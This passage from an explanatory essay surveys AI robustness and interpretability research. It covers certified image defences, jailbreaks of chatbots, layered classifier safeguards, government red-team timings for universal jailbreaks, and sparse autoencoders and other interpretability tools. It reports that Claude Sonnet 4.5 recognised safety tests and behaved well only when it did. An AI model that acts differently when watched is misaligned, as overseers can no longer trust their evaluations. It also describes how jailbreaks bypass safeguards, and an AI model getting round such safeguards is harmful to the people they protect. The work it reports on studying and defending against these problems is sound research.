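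This was a second conceptual jump. It relied on a statistical fact about votes instead of asking whether a network resists known attacks, and it made proofs possible for networks as large as those used on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of length up to 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea had forerunners in data privacy research, where adding noise also limits how much one small change can affect a result.

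To certify one image, the classifier must label thousands of noisy copies. It only estimates the vote share from this sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the image harder to recognise.

The guarantee is also poorly suited to the leaderboard's limit. Moving all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. To cover that change with noise of 0.5, half the full brightness range, the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. At ImageNet's usual size and its smaller limit of 4/255, the permitted change can be about 6 long, twelve times what the 49% figure covers.

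## Language models and jailbreaks

The image defences all assume a limit on how far an attacker may change a picture. Language models, which learn to continue a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, have no natural equivalent. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chatbot to comply anyway. The attacker is usually the user, who doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone and can send any text of any length.

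A successful attack is also harder to recognise on a chatbot than on an image classifier. A program can count the images a classifier mislabels, but a chatbot's answer may fall somewhere between refusal and real help, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The chatbot may agree to explain something dangerous and then get it wrong, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Some early studies just searched the answers for certain phrases. Most later ones use a second language model as a judge, and such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

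Some benchmarks also combine unrelated behaviours in one score. For example, they may count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score then partly reflects what the developer chose to forbid.

### The argument that the field is treading water

Schwinn and colleagues argue that jailbreak research risks making little progress despite a great deal of effort. They think this already happened in research on defending image models, because researchers pursued benchmark scores at the expense of careful testing. Other researchers later exposed the failures by breaking more than 50 defences from leading conferences.

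They doubt that outsiders will correct the language-model literature to the same extent. Even the smallest models commonly used in this research have more than 7 billion parameters, so fewer people can afford to repeat a test. Many of the most important models are also commercial products whose workings are secret. When a known attack stops working on one of them, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has just filtered out that attack.

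Weak attacks also make it hard to evaluate defences for language models. An attacker with a copy of an undefended image classifier can nearly always defeat it, so when an attack on a defended one fails, the defence is probably the reason. Gradient methods work much less well on text, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. In early 2025, automated attacks did worse than skilled people and often failed even against undefended models, so a defence may have survived them only because the attacks were weak.

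As a remedy, they propose working on smaller problems with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives one particular hidden input, and researchers could then compare how well different programs search for that input. Everyone would know that a solution exists, and nobody would have to judge whether an answer was harmful. They also want researchers to use open models and public leaderboards, which made results comparable in the image work.

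They also discuss objections to their own position. Simplified problems may leave out what matters, since people have found serious weaknesses in real chatbots by hand after automated attacks missed them. Models also improve so quickly that solutions to simplified problems may soon be obsolete. Finally, defenders can also make use of what a text means. With images, attempts to detect tiny changes mostly failed, and a classifier's output was only a label. But an answer that helps someone build a weapon has to convey how to build it, and a separate program can look for that. This last objection has held up well, because the best-documented defences since then work this way.

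### Training the model itself

The basic defense against jailbreaks is refusal training, in which developers train the model on harmful requests and reward it for declining them. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment is a later version that teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. How broadly the model refuses depends on its training, and anyone who has a copy of the model can cheaply remove the refusal behavior.

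Adversarial training, the method behind most of the gains on images, is harder to apply to language models. It needs a strong attack at every training step, and searching through possible texts for one is slow and unreliable. Some researchers therefore alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the words. Activations can change by small amounts, so gradients can guide the attack, but ordinary chatbot users have no access to them. Schwinn and colleagues described making even a 7-billion-parameter model robust as an open challenge.

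Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated most of the published ones.

### Screening the conversation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added separate classifiers around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built them. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then generated example questions and answers for each category. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples and added simulated jailbreak attempts.

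The developers trained two smaller language models on this material. One screens the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the chatbot produces it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. When a new danger appears, the developers can revise the list and generate new training data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Such strategies are the main worry because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even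 half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, so Anthropic trained a second version and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this more practical version.

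Testers later broke this generation too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further testing of a first-generation system, which found four strategies that got the system to answer every target question at half detail or better. The strategies took an average of 27 hours each to find.

### The second generation

In the new design, the team first began judging each answer together with its question, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. This made serious weaknesses rarer but increased the compute required by half. The team then had a classifier that uses little compute screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

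The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. In its simplest form, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. On one mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those conversations, the system averages the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

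Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious attacks found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
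| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing overhead is large and well established. The first generation added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, while the new system adds less than 1%. How much refusals improved depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the first-generation system's rate in their own tests was only 0.073%.

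The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but its low rate of serious attacks is based on only one such attack. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected to find three or four in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. All three newer designs did better than the old one, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is unclear. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

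### How long a jailbreak takes

A company's tests of its own defence are the kind of evidence that misled image researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Jailbreaking the later system required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

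The gains are very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's team of attackers, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological questions and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models cannot force users to keep a separate classifier switched on, or repair copies that people already have.

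More capable models have not been much more resistant to jailbreaks. In a public attack competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies recalls that some researchers had expected capable models to recognise jailbreaks without special defences. AISI attributes the improvement in robustness mostly to the effort and money that companies put into building and testing safeguards.

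The 2026 results show no second improvement of that size. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results concern hacking, so they aren't directly comparable with the biology series.

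The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is also becoming a worse measure of how well a system is defended. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, finding another jailbreak depends more on computing power than on an expert's time.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost in money instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports testing four leading models under identical conditions in July. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. GPT-5.6's result need not conflict with AISI's, since OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported before launch and the two teams ran different tests. The public comparison also provides part of what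 Schwinn and colleagues wanted, although outsiders still cannot fully inspect the commercial models it covers.

### A jump or layered engineering

Attack time rose fortyfold within six months. This looks like a discontinuity, but it can't be converted into years of progress because the comparison covers only two systems and there is no earlier trend to measure it against. The figure is also for one of the most heavily defended subjects.

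The closest thing to a new idea was adding a separate check on the chatbot's output instead of relying on the chatbot to resist every possible prompt. That changed what developers could achieve at a tolerable cost. The parts were mostly familiar, since linear probes date from at least 2016 and combining classifiers that make different mistakes is a long-established technique. The second generation's first cut in computing cost was 5.4-fold, of which a threefold saving came from a newer classifier model and a more efficient way of running it. The layered approach worked because companies kept paying to add more layers.

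The gain has lasted in that breaking the best systems still takes experts hours, where it once took minutes. No version has stayed secure for long, and Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it", because attackers improve as well. Even so, AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

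The standard that jailbreak defenses must meet also rises as models become more capable, because a successful jailbreak then gives the attacker more. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, a step separate from the delay to its next training run. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A jailbreak filter that works as well as before can therefore become inadequate when the model behind it becomes more dangerous. The CIFAR-10 test, by contrast, stays the same, so a network that scored 70% keeps that score unless someone finds a better attack.

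## Sparse autoencoders and the tangled neurons of language models

The probe in Anthropic's newest jailbreak defence can flag a conversation as dangerous, but it doesn't show what the model is computing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain that computation by taking a trained network apart and working out what each piece does.

The first successes came from image classifiers, between about 2014 and 2020. Each neuron in a network is an arithmetic unit that outputs a number, and it "fires" when that number is high. Some neurons fired only on things with an obvious name. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes one neuron that detected wheels and another that detected cars. Researchers could trace how the car detector combined the presence of wheels below the car's body with other visual signals. They call a group of connected parts like this a circuit.

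Other neurons made less sense. One in Inception v1, a Google image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of them in machine learning to a 2016 paper.

In language models, most neurons are like this. Amodei and Chris Olah, who had led much of the vision work, turned to language when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They soon found a few simple mechanisms, such as one for copying earlier text, but the vast majority of neurons responded to a jumble of words and concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so you can tell very little about what the model is doing from the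 fact that it fired.

### Five features in two dimensions

One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature can be represented by any direction in that space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

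Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a network small enough to understand completely. The network receives a list $x$ of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to restore the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of the weight matrix $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying $h$ by $W^T$ estimates each feature by measuring how far $h$ points in that feature's direction. The biases $b$ shift each estimate up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

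Suppose the network must store five features in two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, it stores only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. If they are rare, it stores all five. When they are also equally important and each is present 5% of the time, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by $\cos 72° = 0.31$. Corners farther apart overlap by $\cos 144° = -0.81$. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU correctly turns the negative readings into zeros but leaves the false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove them, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.69. The trained network balances these two errors with a slight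 negative bias and slightly longer directions.

The errors get much worse when two features appear together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reads only 0.19 before the bias is added, because their directions partly cancel. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Rare features can share space with few of these errors because they seldom appear together. If each feature appears 5% of the time, two or more appear together in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each appears half the time.

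Elhage and colleagues also calculated how much of the space each feature gets. For the pentagon, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps with all five directions:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} \approx \frac{2}{5}$$

Five features that each take up two-fifths of a dimension exactly fill the two dimensions. Neither hidden number stands for any one feature, so someone who looked at them separately would find two polysemantic neurons.

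Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the idea of superposition predated their work. Neuroscientists had long studied codes that spread information over many cells, and mathematicians had studied how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Elhage and colleagues contributed by showing superposition arise during training in a case where the true features were known. They warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

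Whether a layer of a trained network holds more features than it has dimensions is still partly unsettled. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet shown this by directly counting features from a stated list. Theorists are still working on the idea, as in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

Superposition may also be connected to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers, since overlapping features can interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial task in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction. Applying that remedy to a real model would require knowing how many features the model has.

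### Separating the features

Anthropic tried the obvious solution, which was to train language models without superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, even in a network forced to use one neuron at a time.

Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that word right but guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron predicts text better, so ordinary language-model training favours it.

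They therefore left the model as it was and separated the features afterwards, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network with two parts, trained on the language model's activations. The encoder takes a list of activations $a$ and calculates how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{a} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

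Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights and biases. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty makes training favour dictionaries in which a few features are enough for any one input. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once and rebuild the activations without finding anything meaningful. If this worked on the pentagon, the autoencoder would recover the five original features from the two muddled numbers.

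An SAE learns its features without a preset list of concepts. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most, and for large dictionaries they use another language model to name the features.

The method descends from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to model how the brain's visual system might represent natural images. In signal processing, later work on compressed sensing established conditions under which a sparse signal can be recovered from far fewer measurements than its length. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic techniques from this literature, then chose the simpler autoencoder because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful technique might extract features that the language model could not access.

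"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. The typical feature was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron, and changing a feature affected the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's description.

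A second group, led by Hoagy Cunningham, reached similar results independently and published at about the same time. Both groups drew on interim work by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had tried the method on superposition. The overlap is unsurprising, because *Toy Models of Superposition* had listed this kind of dictionary learning as one of three ways forward.

Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory.

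### Thirty million features and the first circuits

The method scaled up quickly. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The previous year's largest dictionary was 256 times smaller. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models, and producing them took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3.

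The Claude dictionaries included features for insecure code, flattery, deception and power-seeking. Strengthening a feature changed the model's behaviour to match what the feature represented. For example, Claude kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations when the bridge's feature was strengthened. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers had selected these successes and tuned the strength of each change by hand. The dictionaries were also far from complete. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

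In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing to trace how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features doesn't show. The method uses a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the computation in a model's layers instead of just rebuilding the activations. Researchers can then graph which features strengthen which others for a given prompt. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Other graphs showed the model planning rhymes ahead when writing poetry.

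These graphs leave out a lot. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which make the copy match the original on that prompt but explain nothing. On an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence in the graph ran through error nodes, compared with 63% when each layer had a separate transcoder. The method also treats the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

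An Anthropic test from May 2026 gives a rough idea of how much the circuits add. A language model had to pick, from a few similar-looking features, the one that would steer a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given each feature's effects on later features and on the output words. The extra information helped, but the result was still closer to guessing than to reliable prediction.

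### Optimism at Anthropic, disappointment at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that "multiple recent breakthroughs" had convinced him the field was on the right track. He said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, as an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, the mature tool might come years after the systems it was meant to check.

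His practical evidence was an exercise in which one Anthropic team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise was weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

A month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much less encouraging result. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, SAEs should already outperform simpler methods at some useful task. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks, from the activations of a Gemma 2 model. The hardest part used datasets and jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training.

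A linear probe did better than the SAE-based detectors on the unfamiliar prompts, where they had expected SAEs to have an advantage. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe, which weighs all the activations. The probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

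Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly. But the SAEs also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too.

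Other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found that SAEs did not consistently beat simple methods. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could. SAEs did poorly at unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. In a comparison of ways to steer a model towards a concept, scored from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894 and SAE features averaged 0.165. Better selection of features has since raised the SAE score considerably, according to Shi and colleagues, though prompting still scores higher.

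Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues did not think any one failure was decisive, since each task might have been a poor fit for the method. They were more troubled by how hard it was to find tasks where SAEs clearly outperformed other methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour when nobody knows what to look for.

### What a better reconstruction score is worth

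In December 2025 the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would choose a problem that mattered for safety, find a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest methods first. The team said it had made slower progress in 2024 than it could have, because it had judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. New designs kept improving that score, but the error remained well above zero, and nobody knew what reducing it implied about understanding a model. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs would make models interpretable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanies Kantamneni and colleagues' study, likewise warns that the score may be a poor guide to usefulness.

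Later experiments support this complaint. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study that built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained SAEs to find them. Two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the directions. Another design recovered nearly all of them. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a respectable reconstruction score there can't show whether an SAE has found them.

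The same study trained SAEs on a real language model but froze part of each at its random starting values, or barely let it change. These SAEs came close to normal ones on several standard tests. For example, when another model used descriptions of features to predict when they would fire, it scored 0.87 for these SAEs and 0.90 for normal ones. Other tests show a larger difference. In an experiment on controlling how GPT-2 works out which name comes next in a sentence, an SAE with frozen random directions did markedly worse than a trained one.

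The sparsity penalty can produce misleading features. In one Gemma model, an SAE feature responds to words that begin with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" already carries that information. Activating both features would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Someone monitoring the first feature would find that its description fits nearly every example, but would still miss some words that begin with S.

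Google DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%, so access to the model's activations had partly repaired a safety test that no longer worked.

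SAEs did no better than ordinary steering on this problem, even though people had hoped they would find clean directions for abstract concepts. The 8% figure should also be treated with some caution. The subtracted direction might have contained something related to good behaviour as well as test awareness, in which case removing it would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team thought this unlikely.

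### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that their behaviour does not reduce to mechanisms a person could follow. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation someone can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, so it has to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

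Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to several methods that caused excitement and then faded. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A 2021 study of the language model BERT found neurons that seemed to have clear meanings until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Shi and colleagues report that people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated real neurons, and in 82% of the sets for random directions. A 2023 analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model took months and explained only part of one task. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

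That goes too far. Google DeepMind's team agrees that complete reverse-engineering is out of reach for now, but points to several partial successes, including the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a person, and the extraction of a hidden goal. The team thinks a network has some readable structure that accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that nobody has explained. A useful explanation also doesn't have to cover the whole model. Someone who wants to know whether a model is aware of being tested can ignore almost everything else in it.

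The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Partial understanding can reveal a problem, but it can't show that a model has no others, and Amodei hoped to detect most problems reliably. Hendrycks also favours working from the top down, by finding and adjusting directions for broad properties such as honesty. The repair of the Sonnet 4.5 test looks more like this approach than like cataloguing 30 million features.

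### Judging the advance

The most important change was in how researchers understood the problem. Before 2022, they mostly saw polysemantic neurons as an obstacle. Superposition offered an explanation for these neurons and suggested what to look for instead. SAEs then produced readable features from language models whose neurons were mostly unreadable. This change in understanding was a conceptual jump in the sense used here. Researchers' practical abilities changed less, mainly in exploring a model without knowing in advance what to look for.

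As for its size, the years-ahead measure gives no answer, because the field had no agreed metric before the advance and still lacks one. The number of features in a dictionary is something researchers choose. Reconstruction error at least follows a measurable curve. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fit in which the unexplained share of the variation is

$$0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317}$$

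where $D$ is the number of features. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it levels off at almost 19% however large the dictionary gets. Like the curve for robust image classifiers, it suggests that scaling up one method stops paying off well short of a full solution, although the limit is an extrapolation. The change was fairly sudden by the calendar. About six years passed between the first mention of polysemantic neurons and the toy model, then 13 months until *Towards Monosemanticity*, and less than a year until SAEs were running on a commercial model.

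Almost every component was older, including sparse coding and the idea of superposition. The new step was to connect them and show, in a case where the answer was known, that the connection made sense.

Part of the advance has lasted. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 questions that *Toy Models of Superposition* and a 2025 research agenda had left open. By their count, two now have positive answers, including whether dictionary learning can run on a frontier model. Six have negative answers, including whether SAEs reliably recover the model's own features. Most of the others are only partly answered. Anthropic has since changed its priorities, and a newer method translates activations directly into words.

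Still, SAEs do pick up things that a model has learned, so they are not an overturned result like the image defences that scored near zero once someone attacked them properly. In a network trained on chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 at detecting properties of the board, against 0.11 for SAEs trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes, which researchers trained to detect those specific properties, scored 0.98.

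## Translating activations into words, and the dispute over legible neurons

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders still have to work out what each feature means. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces English descriptions of activations. Five months later Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that people can read most neurons in modern networks directly, without a second network to untangle them. Either the method or Cammarata's claim could turn out to be a breakthrough, but outside researchers have only begun to test them.

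### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the model's activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The researchers insert the activations into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a placeholder token's embedding. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activations from the verbaliser's paragraphs alone.

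Nobody knows what a given activation means, so nobody can mark an explanation right or wrong. But researchers can measure whether the text holds enough information to rebuild the numbers. If $h$ is the original list of activations, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$. The researchers report the result as

$$\text{variation explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

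where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its error. That gradient can't pass back through the verbaliser's text output, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first because they had never received activations as input. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained both parts on these descriptions. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

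The formula doesn't reward readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in early runs without the first training stage, some explanations became garbled while the score rose. The readable style comes from Claude's descriptions, which the team acknowledges also introduce some unknown biases.

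### Which parts were new

Researchers had already inserted activations into a model's prompt and asked the model to describe them. Others had trained models, which Karvonen and colleagues call activation oracles, to answer questions about activations. This works better but needs examples with known answers. The reverse step also had a precedent in HyperSteer, a system that turns written instructions into changes to a model's activations. The reconstruction objective is the same as in sparse autoencoders, except that a paragraph replaces the list of features.

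Even the combination had occurred to people before. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens. A researcher named Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time as Anthropic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a working version on a leading commercial model, along with evidence that it helps in safety testing. Earlier methods could either make discoveries without known answers or give descriptions in plain sentences, and this one can do both. It can fairly be called a conceptual jump in the looser sense, although there was no established metric for measuring such a jump.

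### Signs of test awareness

The NLA's clearest success was helping to explain a bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt had given any plausible reason to. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They could check this without the NLA by searching the training data, where they found examples that fit.

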